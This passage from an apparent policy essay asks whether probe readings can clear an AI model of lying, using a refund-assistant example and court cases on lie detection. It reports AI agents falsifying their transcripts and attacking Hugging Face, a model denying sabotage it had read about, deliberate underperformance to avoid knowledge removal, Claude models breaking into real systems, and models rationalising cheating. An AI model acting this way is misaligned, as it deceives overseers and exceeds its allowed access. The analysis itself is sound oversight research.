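The investigator starts with the log, including the system prompt, the customer's messages, every tool call and the exact text each tool returned. If the refund tool returned "refund failed: card expired" just before the assistant announced the refund, a claim of honest error is hard to defend, whatever the probe shows. If the tool returned "refund issued" because of a software fault, the log is about equally strong evidence for honest error, and a probe would add little to the developer's case.

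The log has to record what the model received, which may differ from what the tool sent. The software around a model sometimes shortens long tool results or drops older messages, so an error code at the end of a long result may never have reached the model. The developer can settle this by providing the exact text that went into the model.

Even a complete log can be wrong. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, examined an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR found that some agents had learned to falsify tool results in their own transcripts. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7 percent, contained falsified entries, though all the falsifications METR noticed were small trials. A customer-service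 assistant with a single refund tool is very unlikely to do this, but the investigator can easily rule it out by comparing the log with the payment provider's records.

When the log contains an error message, the developer may argue that the assistant overlooked it, much as Yang and Jia's models failed to use facts they had. If that explanation is right, the assistant should overlook error messages about as often when it has nothing to gain.

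### Asking again without the pressure

The investigator tests the prediction with neutral elicitation, deleting only the shop's instruction to settle complaints in one conversation. Deleting the whole system prompt would also remove whatever the shop had told the assistant about how refunds work, which might change the assistant's beliefs as well as the pressure on it.

One answer isn't enough, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Ten matching answers, the standard in Hollinsworth and colleagues' answer-key test, are a sensible filter for a large dataset but weak proof about a single case. A model that gives an answer only 74 percent of the time will still give it in all ten runs about one time in twenty. Fifty matching answers would support a rate of at least 94 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

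The investigator should also vary the wording and include questions whose correct answers are opposite. In this case, the correct answer can't be yes to both "Has the refund gone out?" and "Is the customer still waiting for her refund?" An assistant that says yes to both probably has no settled belief about the refund, in which case neither "lie" nor "honest error" describes the announcement well.

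The defense fails if the assistant reliably reports that no refund has gone out. It gains real support if the assistant still reports a refund in nearly every run. That support is incomplete, though, because neutral elicitation requires that no competing incentive remain, and deleting an instruction doesn't remove any incentive that training built into the model.

### Changing one feature at a time

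An example from Smith and colleagues shows why that gap matters. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded the model for favoring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues expect this was a reflex, not a plan, but they consider the question open until it is investigated further. Neutral elicitation would show little here because the incentive came from training, and the prompt contains none to remove.

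The investigator can get further by changing what the assistant knows as well as what it stands to gain. For the refund case, the main explanations predict different results:

| Change to the rerun | The assistant misread the tool result | It lied to satisfy the shop's instruction | It learned the announcement in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the instruction to settle complaints in one conversation | Little change | Far fewer false announcements | Little change |
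| Have the tool state plainly that no money has moved | Far fewer false announcements | Little change | Little change |

If the falsehood disappears when the assistant has better information, a gap in knowledge probably caused it. The defense of honest error is much weaker if the falsehood disappears when the incentive is removed. Each change could also reduce the falsehood, for example if the instruction made the assistant too ready to read an unclear message as success.

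Singh, Kroiz and colleagues carried out the most detailed published investigations of this kind in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026). They wanted methods that could "incriminate or exonerate" a model after suspicious behavior, and they practiced on four situations in which models had blown the whistle, deceived, cheated or deliberately underperformed. Changing the prompt or the environment was by far their most effective way to test an explanation. They used only black-box methods, working from the models' text without reading activations, so their results show how much an investigator can learn without a probe but not whether probe results would have supported the same conclusions.

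#### DeepSeek R1 and the sabotaged test

In one situation, Singh and colleagues gave models a simple math test. They included a file with a note they had written as if it came from an earlier instance of the same model. According to the note, the earlier instance had replaced the original questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. At the end, the models filled in a form that included a question about whether they had observed anything suspicious about the test materials or setup. The researchers counted "NO" as deceptive. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave that answer in 46.9 percent of runs.

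R1 might have made an honest error by not counting the note as part of the test materials. To check, the researchers rewrote the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 then had little reason to hide anything and seldom did, so it had evidently understood the question on the form.

Singh and colleagues then tested R1's motive. They kept the weapons story but attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer rather than an earlier instance of R1. R1's deception rate dropped to 7.4 percent, about a sixth of its former level, while no other model's rate fell by more than half. If concern about weapons had been the main cause, the change should have made little difference. Greater trust in a note from itself doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because R1 expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning at similar rates in both versions, 12.2 percent for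 the earlier instance and 16.6 percent for the developer. They tentatively conclude that R1 deceived mainly to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier behavior.

The prompt change is strong evidence that the note's supposed author mattered. The meaning of "consistency" is less clear. The effect depended partly on the note's last lines. R1 deceived much less when the researchers replaced a sentence expressing hope for its understanding with an invitation to make its own decision. They also had R1 regenerate its reasoning whenever the reasoning mentioned the earlier instance. The deception rate fell only to 33.0 percent, a far smaller drop than when they changed the supposed author, so the written reasoning may not contain the whole cause.

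The investigation ruled out one innocent explanation that an honest-error defense could have used, and it left a motive few people would have guessed. R1 had read about the tampering and denied seeing anything suspicious, so a developer could not fairly dispute that it knew what it was hiding. The developer could still fairly dispute that R1 was pursuing a plan about weapons.

#### Underperformance that came from confusion

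Another investigation found evidence in the model's favor. R1 took a math test after reading documentation that said its developers would remove knowledge from it instead of deploying it if it scored above 50 percent. It deliberately underperformed in 60.5 percent of runs. Its reasoning was full of confusion about whether the user wanted a low score, so the underperformance may not have been the self-preservation it looks like.

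Singh and colleagues therefore changed the apparent instruction but kept the threat. In one version, they moved the passage about consequences into a list of removed text, so the rule still applied but the user evidently hadn't meant the model to see it. A model protecting itself should have kept underperforming. When they combined their changes, the rate fell to 4.2 percent for R1 and from 31.6 percent to zero for OpenAI's o3.

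This cleared R1 of scheming, but it doesn't make the wrong answers honest errors. R1 had worked out the right answers to the arithmetic but gave wrong ones because it misunderstood what the user wanted. A developer with similar evidence should argue that the model did not intend to deceive, since it would be false to claim that it believed its answers.

In the same situation, a reasonable test can mislead. When the researchers only added a sentence saying they wanted to measure the model's maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 50 of 143 runs, or 34.9 percent. An investigator who stopped there might have concluded that confusion was not the main cause. But the reasoning text showed that R1 had read the sentence and given the documentation more weight.

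One cause can also hide the effect of another. In a third situation, a model called Kimi K2.5 edited a fundraising email for a company whose main client used its product for surveillance in Myanmar. The model warned the investors in 65 percent of runs. Moving the story to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59 percent, but after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same move lowered it from 19 to 3 percent. In the refund case, deleting the shop's instruction might likewise seem to change nothing because training also favors closing complaints. The investigator should test combinations of changes before ruling out an incentive.

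### The chain of thought

Singh and colleagues read the chain of thought first, to get ideas about what a model might be doing. An investigator should do the same but not use it as evidence until the reruns have shown whether the model behaves as its reasoning suggests.

A chain of thought in which the system notes that the refund failed but plans to announce it anyway is nearly decisive evidence against the defense. If the system instead reasons that "the tool accepted the request, so the refund is done", that helps the developer, especially if changing the tool's message also changes the announcement. The absence of relevant reasoning proves little, since even Cooney and colleagues' judge was close to chance without such reasoning.

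There is some reason to trust the written reasoning of current models. METR found that agents which worked hard to falsify their recorded actions showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. METR is unsure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on chains of thought may have contributed. Smith and colleagues also accept labels based on chains of thought for today's models, but doubt this will always work. Hollinsworth and colleagues see reason for doubt because developers have repeatedly put training pressure on the chain of thought by accident, and because models are becoming more capable even without a chain of thought.

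A developer that relies on this evidence should therefore supply the original text of the reasoning and disclose whether training ever rewarded or penalized its content. Singh and colleagues were less confident about o3 than about R1 because they could not see o3's full reasoning, and a customer who receives only a summary has the same problem.

### Follow-up questions

The assistant's own explanation of why it announced the refund is weak evidence by itself. When Cooney and colleagues questioned Llama-3.3-70B, for example, it confessed to hidden behaviors that it did not have.

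A model's judgment of its own conduct can depend on how the question is worded. In their fourth situation, Singh and colleagues asked a model to find a secret number through a series of unreliable hints. Kimi K2 Thinking often read the number from a file instead. When they asked it afterward whether its own solution had been legitimate, it said yes about 80 percent of the time, but it never said yes when they described the same conduct in the third person. The researchers interpret the difference as rationalization.

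The investigator can copy this design by giving the refund transcript to a fresh instance of the model, presenting it as another assistant's work, and asking whether a refund had gone out when the assistant announced it. If the model defends the announcement in the original conversation but the fresh instance finds no refund, that defense deserves little weight. R1's behavior is another reason for caution, because a model may stand by a statement just to stay consistent with it.

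Questions about motive are harder still. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits to the fundraising email, it cited investor protection in 100 percent of the runs in which it had warned the investors, legal compliance in 97 percent and ethical concerns in 84 percent. Yet removing the ethically troubling content had the largest effect on its behavior. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it put human rights first, which fits that result better. A forced ranking is therefore more useful than an open question, but the researchers could tell which answer was right only by rerunning the task with content removed.

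### Known mistakes and known lies

The last check tests the probe. The investigator collects false statements of the same kind from the same model, and uses the log and the neutral reruns to establish which ones the model believed and which it did not. The investigator then scores both groups with the probe that produced the favorable reading.

This test could follow the design of the experiment in which two model organisms deny the same hidden goal, one lying and one telling the truth. The probe flagged 94 percent of the lying denials and 3 percent of the honest ones. For the refund case, an honest mistake would have to replace the true denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues' training collection already provides part of the material, since it includes assistants that misrepresent earlier tool calls.

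The investigator could train two copies of the model to understand the refund tool's message, "request accepted", differently. One would believe it means the money has left. The other would believe it means only that a review has started, and would be under pressure to close the complaint. The tool would return the same message every time so that the log wouldn't reveal the lies.

The extra training could alter the activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of their organisms, but a refitted probe would not be the one that produced the developer's reading. The investigator should therefore include as many mistakes and lies as possible from the unmodified model, and should keep the layer, threshold and follow-up question unchanged. The choice of follow-up question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest model that Hollinsworth and colleagues used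 to monitor agents, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

If the probe scores the known mistakes and the known lies alike, the favorable reading has no value as evidence, and the case depends on the other checks. If the probe separates them, the investigator has the likelihood ratio that published tests don't provide.

### Published explanations that cite a mistaken belief

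Developers and evaluators have already explained a model's harmful acts by what the model believed, though without probe readings. The clearest example is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which disclosed in July 2026 that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. The prompt said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic attributed most of their conduct to the resulting false belief and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

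The evidence was the prompt, the models' written reasoning and what they did when they found signs that the targets were real. The newest model concluded that its target was real and stopped. This supports the explanation because the model's behavior changed with its belief, but it happened in a single run. Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Other details in the same account count against the explanation. An older model, Opus 4.7, targeted one organization in four runs. It eventually recognized in all four that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. Anthropic says generally that the models that continued assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. A third model, Mythos 5, wrote that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded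 itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. It may have believed this, but the belief also allowed it to continue its task. It would be useful to rerun the case with nothing for the model to gain from that conclusion and see whether it still reaches it.

Outsiders could check little of this at first, because Anthropic promised to release only one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the affected organizations. In September, Anthropic published a new assessment of a fourth incident and announced an agreement for METR to investigate. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.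 METR does not appear to have published any findings yet.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation and describes how the company discovered its mistake. If that account is right, a mistaken-belief explanation failed within about two months, and it was the developer that found the fault, at a time when outsiders had little means of doing so.

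METR's report on the Hugging Face attack also cites the agents' mistaken belief that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check how they had completed their tasks. OpenAI had set up no such check. The belief explains why the agents tried to falsify the transcripts, but METR does not treat it as an excuse, because their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks. A sincere belief helps the defense only if the AI believed the disputed statement itself. A refund assistant could believe that the customer would get her money eventually and still know that no refund had gone out.

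Outsiders had much better access in this case. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and saw about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They could not query the main model, so they could not rerun its decisions under changed conditions. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited the published excerpts of original reasoning to thirty. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

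The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR also wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehavior, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Few customers with a missing refund could obtain such an investigation. The developer would have to run most of the checks itself and publish enough for others to repeat them.

### Two outcomes of the refund case

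Suppose the developer has published the same favorable reading in two versions of the refund case. An investigator then carries out the checks, with these invented results:

| Check | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result in the log | "Request accepted"; the payment system rejected it later | "Refund failed: card expired" |
| 50 reruns with the shop's instruction in place | 47 announce a refund | 34 announce a refund |
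| 50 reruns without the instruction | 46 announce a refund | 3 announce a refund |
| 50 reruns with the instruction, where the tool states that no money has moved | 2 announce a refund | 33 announce a refund |
| Chain of thought | Infers from the message that the refund is complete | Notes the failure, then turns to closing the complaint |
| Fresh instance reviewing the transcript | Finds that a refund went out | Finds that the refund failed |

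The investigator also runs the probe on 60 known mistakes and 60 known lies. Of these, 45 mistakes and 6 lies score as low as the disputed announcement. The likelihood ratio is (6/60) / (45/60), or 0.13. This is better than one would expect from most published results.

In version A, the assistant made the false statement because it mistook an accepted request for a completed refund. It did so with or without the incentive, and it stopped when the tool's message became clear. On that evidence, the investigator might put the chance of a lie at 10 percent, and the probe would lower it to about 1.5 percent. The defense succeeds against the charge of lying, though the other evidence was nearly enough before anyone read the activations. The customer can still ask why the developer released an assistant that couldn't tell an accepted request from a completed refund.

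In version B, the assistant made the false statement when it had an incentive to close the complaint. Without that incentive, it reported the failure in 47 of 50 runs. It also had the error message and wrote about the failure before announcing the refund. Given this evidence, the investigator might put the chance of a lie at 99 percent. The same probe reading lowers that only to 93 percent, even if the probe's errors are unrelated to the other evidence. One in ten known lies scored as low as the disputed announcement, which was most likely another such lie.

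## Whether excusing and accusing readings should meet the same standard

In both versions of the refund case, a court or regulator would have to decide whether to consider the developer's reading, what the developer must report with it, and how much weight to give it. People arguing about whether excusing and accusing readings deserve equal treatment often treat these three questions as one, although the answers differ.

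Courts can apply the same rules for admitting and reporting a probe's readings whether the readings excuse or accuse the AI system. For example, a court could admit readings only if someone has measured the probe's errors on the kind of statement in dispute, and could require every report to include the raw score, the threshold and both error rates. Such rules can't fix how much weight a reading deserves, because that depends on the probe's detection rate and false-positive rate.

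One example is the polygraph, which records blood pressure, breathing and sweating during questioning. *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012) cites an analysis commissioned by the U.S. Department of Defense, in which the polygraph detected 59 percent of lies and passed 92 percent of truthful answers. A failed test therefore multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.59/0.08, or 7.4, and a passed test multiplies them by 0.41/0.92, or 0.45. If a lie and a truthful answer were equally likely beforehand, the chance of a lie is 88 percent after a failed test and 31 percent after a passed one. A court that admitted both results could give the failed test more weight and still treat the two sides equally.

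### *United States v. Semrau*

American courts faced a similar problem in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, when a human defendant offered brain scans as proof of his good faith. Judge Stranch (2012) wrote for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that no American court had yet ruled on whether a criminal trial could admit lie detection based on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

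Lorne Semrau was a psychologist whose two companies supplied psychiatric care to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Psychiatrists recorded their visits under one billing code, and he told his staff to bill many of those visits under a code that paid more. Prosecutors charged him with 60 counts of healthcare fraud and 12 of money laundering. He argued in part that the codes were confusing and that any wrong billing was unintentional. He therefore needed to show what he had believed, as does a developer that pleads honest error.

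#### Three scans

Semrau's lawyer approached Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, a company that sold lie detection by brain scan. Laken agreed to test Semrau and testify for free. He and the lawyer wrote the questions about the charges together, including "Did you bill CPT Code 99312 to cheat or defraud Medicare?" In the scanner, a display told Semrau whether to lie or tell the truth when answering each of these questions. Laken's method assumes that lying makes certain brain regions work harder, so it would count as a sign of honesty if those regions were less active during the supposedly truthful answers than during the instructed lies.

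On December 30, 2009, Semrau had two scans of about sixteen minutes each. Laken's analysis found him "not deceptive" in the first, which covered the billing codes, and "being deceptive" in the second, which covered separate charges about billing for tests of involuntary movements. Semrau had complained of being very tired, so Laken shortened the questions and scanned him again on the second topic on the evening of January 12. This time the result was "not deceptive".

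Laken also had a statistical reason for discounting the failed scan. He testified that his method had "a huge false positive problem" and misclassified truthful people as liars 60 to 70 percent of the time. In one study, it correctly identified only 6 percent of truthful people. His report therefore described a finding of deception as "only accurate 6 percent of the time" and a finding of truthfulness as "100% accurate".

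Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that Laken had misinterpreted the 6 percent figure. The share of truthful people who pass a test is different from the chance that someone who fails it is a liar. Suppose the test flagged every liar and 94 percent of truthful people. Starting from even odds, the probability that a person who failed was a liar would be 1/(1 + 0.94), or 52 percent. The failed scan would be almost worthless as evidence, but it would not be evidence of honesty, as it would be if that probability were 6 percent.

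The same figure is a problem for the favorable scans, because if only 6 percent of truthful people pass a scan, and the scans are independent, a truthful Semrau would have passed at least two out of three only about 1 percent of the time. Passing would still favor honesty if liars pass even more rarely, so the case for Semrau depended on how often liars pass. Imrey testified that Laken's error rates were based on "almost no data" and did not apply to Semrau's examinations.

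#### Laken's concessions and the missing prosecutors

Under cross-examination, Laken agreed that the scans could show only whether Semrau had been truthful overall, not whether he had answered any particular question truthfully. Laken said it was "certainly possible" that Semrau had lied on some of the most important questions, and he could not say how many lies a person might tell and still get a result of "not deceptive". He also agreed that the scans showed what Semrau believed during the test, which might differ from what he had believed years earlier when he sent the bills.

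Nobody had told the prosecution about the tests beforehand, so it could not propose questions or observe. According to Stanford Law School's *fMRI Lie Detection Fails Its First Hearing on Reliability*, the magistrate judge found that Semrau had "risked nothing", because Laken had testified that Cephos would never have released unfavorable results.

#### The grounds for exclusion

The trial court excluded the scans, and the appeals court upheld the decision on two independent grounds. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Laken's method was testable, and other scientists had reviewed some of the research. But nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, where volunteers "stole" a ring or a watch and could earn a little money if their lie went undetected. Semrau, by contrast, faced prison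 over conduct that had lasted for years. Stranch doubted that anyone could measure the error rate for such cases, since only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

His tests also departed from the published studies. He was 63, and their subjects were 18 to 50. None of the studies appeared to have used a third scan after the first two disagreed. The opinion calls the third scan a "best two out of three re-test" and warns that Laken's explanation for the failed scan could justify testing anyone repeatedly until they passed.

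Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The court excluded the scans under this rule because their reliability was in doubt, the prosecution was absent from the testing, and the scans could not support any particular answer. The jury had to judge dozens of separate acts, and a finding that Semrau was truthful overall would not have helped it judge any one of them.

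The jury convicted him on three counts, all concerning the billing codes, the topic on which he had passed the scan at the first attempt. It acquitted him of every charge about the movement tests, the topic of the scan he had initially failed. This doesn't prove the scans wrong, because a verdict doesn't establish what a defendant knew. The court also wrote that a better technology, perhaps one "not yet envisioned", might one day be valuable enough to admit.

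### Which of these faults a probe reading shares

The most serious shared fault is the unknown error rate, since nobody has measured how probes score honest mistakes. A court that applied *Semrau* to the refund case could exclude the reading for this reason alone.

Repeat testing is a bigger problem with probes than it was with Semrau's brain scans. His third scan required another appointment and left a record that the prosecution could ask about. A developer can try a hundred combinations of layer, threshold and training data in an afternoon, and each might seem technically justified. The accuser is also likely to be absent during the testing, since a customer typically learns of the reading only when the developer publishes it.

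Other faults are avoidable. A probe can score a single reply, so the developer need not make Laken's concession about individual answers, unless the score is an average over a whole conversation. If the developer has kept the exact input and the same version of the model, it can also run the text through again and obtain nearly the same activations, whereas no one can scan Semrau's brain as it was when he sent the bills. This advantage is smaller for probes that need a follow-up question, because that question was not part of the disputed exchange.

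The court's worry that only the defendant knows the truth also applies less to a model. Investigators can rerun the refund assistant under changed conditions and build a set of known mistakes and known lies. The accuser's expert can repeat the measurement with another probe if the developer gives access. These advantages over a brain scan help only a developer that has done this work. A single published reading has most of the weaknesses of Semrau's scans.

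### Leniency toward the accused

People generally consider convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. On this view, a court should hear weaker evidence from the accused than from the accuser. The U.S. Supreme Court has given this idea some constitutional support.

In *Chambers v. Mississippi* (1973), the defendant wanted to show that another man had confessed to three people. One state rule barred the defendant from challenging the man's testimony because the defense had called the man as a witness. Another rule excluded the three people's testimony about the confessions. The Supreme Court held that the two rules together denied the defendant due process.

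The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987) concerned a less reliable kind of evidence. Vickie Rock was charged with manslaughter after her husband died from a gunshot during a fight. She could not remember the details until a psychologist hypnotized her. She then recalled that her finger had not been on the trigger and that the gun had gone off when her husband grabbed her arm. A gun expert found that the weapon could fire without anyone pulling the trigger. Arkansas excluded all hypnotically refreshed testimony as unreliable. The Court ruled that a state may not apply such a blanket exclusion to a defendant's own testimony, because hypnotically refreshed memories may be reliable in a particular case. It noted that the expert's finding corroborated Rock's account and that recordings of the hypnosis sessions indicated the psychologist had not prompted her answers.

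A developer could argue that its position is similar to the defendant's in *Rock*, because it has a reading of doubtful reliability, supporting evidence from the log and a full record of how it made the measurement. But *Rock* protects a defendant's right to tell her own story, and a later case shows how much that matters.

Edward Scheffer, an airman working as a drug informant for the Air Force, denied using drugs during a polygraph test, and the Air Force examiner found no deception. A urine sample he had given shortly before tested positive for methamphetamine. At his court-martial, he said he had not knowingly taken the drug and offered the polygraph result as support, but a military rule barred all polygraph evidence. In *United States v. Scheffer*, Justice Thomas (1998) upheld the rule, holding that governments may exclude defense evidence unless the exclusion is arbitrary or disproportionate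 to its purpose. The rule had excluded only an expert's opinion that Scheffer was telling the truth, and he had been free to give his own account of the facts.

A probe reading is much more like that opinion than like Vickie Rock's testimony. Without the reading, a developer can still present the tool log, the reruns and its employees' testimony.

But the comparison with Scheffer isn't exact. Thomas gave three reasons for the ban: the polygraph's disputed reliability, the jury's job of deciding who is credible, and the time courts would spend arguing about the tests. Only three other justices joined the parts of his opinion about the last two. The concern about the jury also applies poorly to an AI system, because jurors can't watch the refund assistant testify as they would a defendant, and its belief is a disputed fact about how a product worked. Doubt about reliability, the reason a majority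 accepted, is therefore the better reason for excluding a probe reading, and better measurements could overcome it.

#### Applying the argument to a company

The right to present a defense protects people accused of crimes. In a footnote to *Rock*, the U.S. Supreme Court says that the right to testify also extends to some other proceedings, such as those to revoke parole or probation or to end welfare benefits, where a person could lose liberty or basic income. A company defending a claim over 84 dollars is entitled to a hearing, but it has a much weaker case for relaxed rules of evidence.

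The argument from the cost of errors also weakens. Let *c* be the cost of wrongly finding against a defendant, divided by the cost of wrongly clearing one, and let *P* be the probability that the accusation is true. Finding against the defendant has the lower expected cost if

(1 − *P*) × *c* < *P*, or *P* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If wrongly convicting someone is 19 times as bad as wrongly acquitting them, *c* is 19 and the court should convict only when *P* exceeds 95 percent. In an ordinary civil dispute, the two errors are about equally bad, so *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent. In a regulatory case, *c* could be below 1. If an assistant that misleads customers would go on doing so to thousands of people, wrongly clearing it might be four times as bad as wrongly restricting it, and the threshold would drop to 20 percent.

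The reading's likelihood ratio does not contain *c*. If a court has already set a demanding standard of proof to protect the accused, giving an excusing reading extra weight would count that concern twice.

Defenders of leniency can answer that they are asking courts only to admit the evidence, not to give it extra weight. A court can discount weak evidence after hearing it, but evidence the court never hears can't help an innocent defendant. This is a good answer where someone could go to prison, for instance if prosecutors charged an executive with fraud over what the company's assistant told customers. It gives a developer little help in a civil case, because the customer could ask the court to admit weak evidence for her side on the same terms.

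### A stricter standard for developers

A developer usually holds the model, chooses the probe and shapes the training, whereas Semrau had no such control over his own brain. Each kind of control gives the developer a way to obtain a favorable reading from a model that lied. It can deny outsiders the access they would need to check the result, and it can choose a probe whose training material suits its case. It could also train the model, deliberately or by accident, so that its lies no longer affect the activations the probe reads.

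Keckler, in *Cross-Examining the Brain*, gives another reason for strictness, which is that defendants who volunteer for unreliable tests may be disproportionately dishonest. An honest person often has other evidence, so an accurate test adds little and an inaccurate one could hurt their case. A liar who expects to lose has more to gain from a test that makes mistakes. Keckler proposes that courts at first admit brain scans only as evidence against the person tested. Applied to AI, this rule would let a customer use a probe reading to challenge the assistant's honesty but stop the developer from using one to defend it.

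Keckler's argument is less persuasive when applied to developers that run probes on every conversation for their own monitoring. A court then cannot infer anything about the strength of the case from the decision to test, though it might still be able to from the decision to publish.

A developer can also give up much of its control by letting an independent examiner choose the probe and threshold, measure the probe's errors on the same model, and only then score the disputed reply. This would answer the objection about who chose the probe and give the customer a result she could check. Training might still have hidden the lies, so the examiner would also need the training records. If the model's weights are public, the developer has less of an advantage because outsiders can run their own probes. A rule that still rejected excusing readings after these precautions would punish honest developers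 for a problem they had fixed.

It would also give them less reason to pay for independent tests. Keckler likewise complains that the general ban on polygraph evidence gives examiners little incentive to improve, but his own example suggests that admitting it may not help much either. Massachusetts began to allow polygraph evidence at the judge's discretion in 1978, hoping that examiners would develop better methods, and excluded it again in 1989 because they had not. Keckler attributes this mainly to flaws in the polygraph itself. Probes have improved quickly with no prospect of use in court, so the incentive may matter less for them.

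The case for strictness therefore supports conditions on access and independence more than a higher standard for readings just because they excuse the system. The same conditions should apply to an accuser in the same position. A rival company that trained its own probe on a public model and published only the score suggesting a lie would deserve as much suspicion as the developer.

### Equal standards

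A regulator that accepts a probe's flag as evidence of lying has accepted that the probe measures something relevant, so it seems unfair for that regulator to reject a reading from the same probe because the result helps the developer. Likewise, a company that offers a negative reading as proof of honesty can't reasonably dismiss the probe as experimental when it flags another statement by the company's model.

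Justice Stevens, dissenting from Thomas's opinion, made this kind of argument for Scheffer. The military had given hundreds of thousands of polygraph tests and routinely used them for official decisions, yet it would not let an accused airman use one in his defense. The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that federal agencies had run nearly 35,000 polygraph tests in the previous year, mainly on job applicants. Stevens also noted that the rule would admit the urine test and exclude the polygraph even if the polygraph were more reliable.

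Thomas replied that the government used polygraphs mainly to screen personnel and sometimes in investigations, and that neither use made them reliable enough for a trial. A regulator could give the same answer about probes. It might use a probe to choose which of a million transcripts to read first, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of reading, without having to trust that probe to decide a case. Consistency requires equal treatment only when both sides want to use the reading for the same purpose. If the regulator cited a flag as proof of lying in an enforcement action, it could no longer use this argument to reject the developer's reading.

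Another reply is that an instrument can be much better at detecting lies than at confirming honesty. In Scheffer's case, the Supreme Court heard that a person who shows no reaction to a question may still be lying. This is a reason to give the two results different weights, but it doesn't weaken the case for admitting both. The difference also doesn't always favor the accuser. Flags from a monitoring probe are stronger evidence than its negative readings, but Laken claimed nearly the opposite for his scans. If truthful people passed 6 percent of the time and liars 1 percent, a failed scan would have a likelihood ratio for lying of 0.99/0.94, or 1.05, and would be almost no evidence of a lie. A passed scan would have a ratio of 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. If liars also passed 6 percent of the time, that ratio would be 1. A court therefore has to ask for both error rates rather than assume that accusing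 results always count for more.

American courts have refused brain scans from both sides. In *Wilson v. Corestaff Services* (2010), a woman had accused an employment agency of retaliating against her for reporting sexual harassment. She offered a scan of her main witness, and a New York judge excluded it. Meixner's *Liar, Liar, Jury's the Trier?* (2012) contrasts this ruling, which relied mainly on the rule that credibility is for the jury, with *Semrau*, which relied largely on the method's unproven accuracy. Meixner prefers the second approach because research can solve a problem of accuracy but cannot satisfy a rule that reserves credibility for jurors. He also cites evidence that ordinary people are poor at judging honesty from behavior. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* describes a third refusal, in a 2012 Maryland murder trial,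 where the scan might have helped the defendant.

These decisions treated the parties equally by admitting readings from neither. As probes improve, courts could instead admit readings from either side under the same conditions and weigh each by its measured error rate.

### One tool among many, or proof of belief

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several useful tools for auditing a model, even if it responds to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehavior. The strong hope is that a detector can support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. The researchers consider only the weak hope plausible with current methods.

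One of their arguments for pursuing the strong hope is that a single dangerous action may look the same as a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. If a detector could show that the model also held a harmful goal, that would be better evidence that it would try again. A developer that pleads honest error wants to draw the opposite inference, that the model held no such goal or belief and only made a mistake. Both inferences require a reliable measurement of belief.

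If the developer offers the reading as its main proof, the defense works only if the strong hope is true, and the defense currently fails. The reading can be much less accurate if the developer presents it alongside the log and the reruns. In version A of the refund case, the other evidence was nearly enough on its own.

However, the weak hope is not quite enough even for this modest use. An auditor can use a signal of general misbehavior to decide where to look, then read the transcript to find out what happened. A developer wants the probe's reading itself to help settle what happened. If the probe responds to misbehavior in general, a low score might mean only that a polite customer-service reply doesn't resemble the misbehavior in the probe's training data. The probe can often be wrong and still help the defense, but only if it can tell lies from mistakes in statements like the disputed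 one.

An accuser can make use of the weak hope more easily than a developer can. The accuser can cite a flag to request logs and reruns, which may then prove the accusation without further reliance on the probe. A developer typically offers a favorable reading as a reason to stop investigating, which requires the strong hope. But an accuser who treats the flag itself as proof that the model lied needs the strong hope too.

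### How the burden of proof changes the answer

Whether a reading is sufficient depends on who has to prove what. In most civil cases, the customer must show that her claim is more likely true than not. Some claims, such as actual malice in an American defamation suit by a public figure, need "clear and convincing" evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach official numbers to the two higher standards, so the table uses 75 and 95 percent as illustrations. It also includes a case where a developer must show a regulator, with 95 percent confidence, that its model did not lie.

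To lower the chance of a lie from *p* to a limit *t*, a reading needs a likelihood ratio no higher than

(*t* / (1 − *t*)) / (*p* / (1 − *p*))

The table gives that ratio for three starting points, which represent how bad the other evidence looks for the developer.

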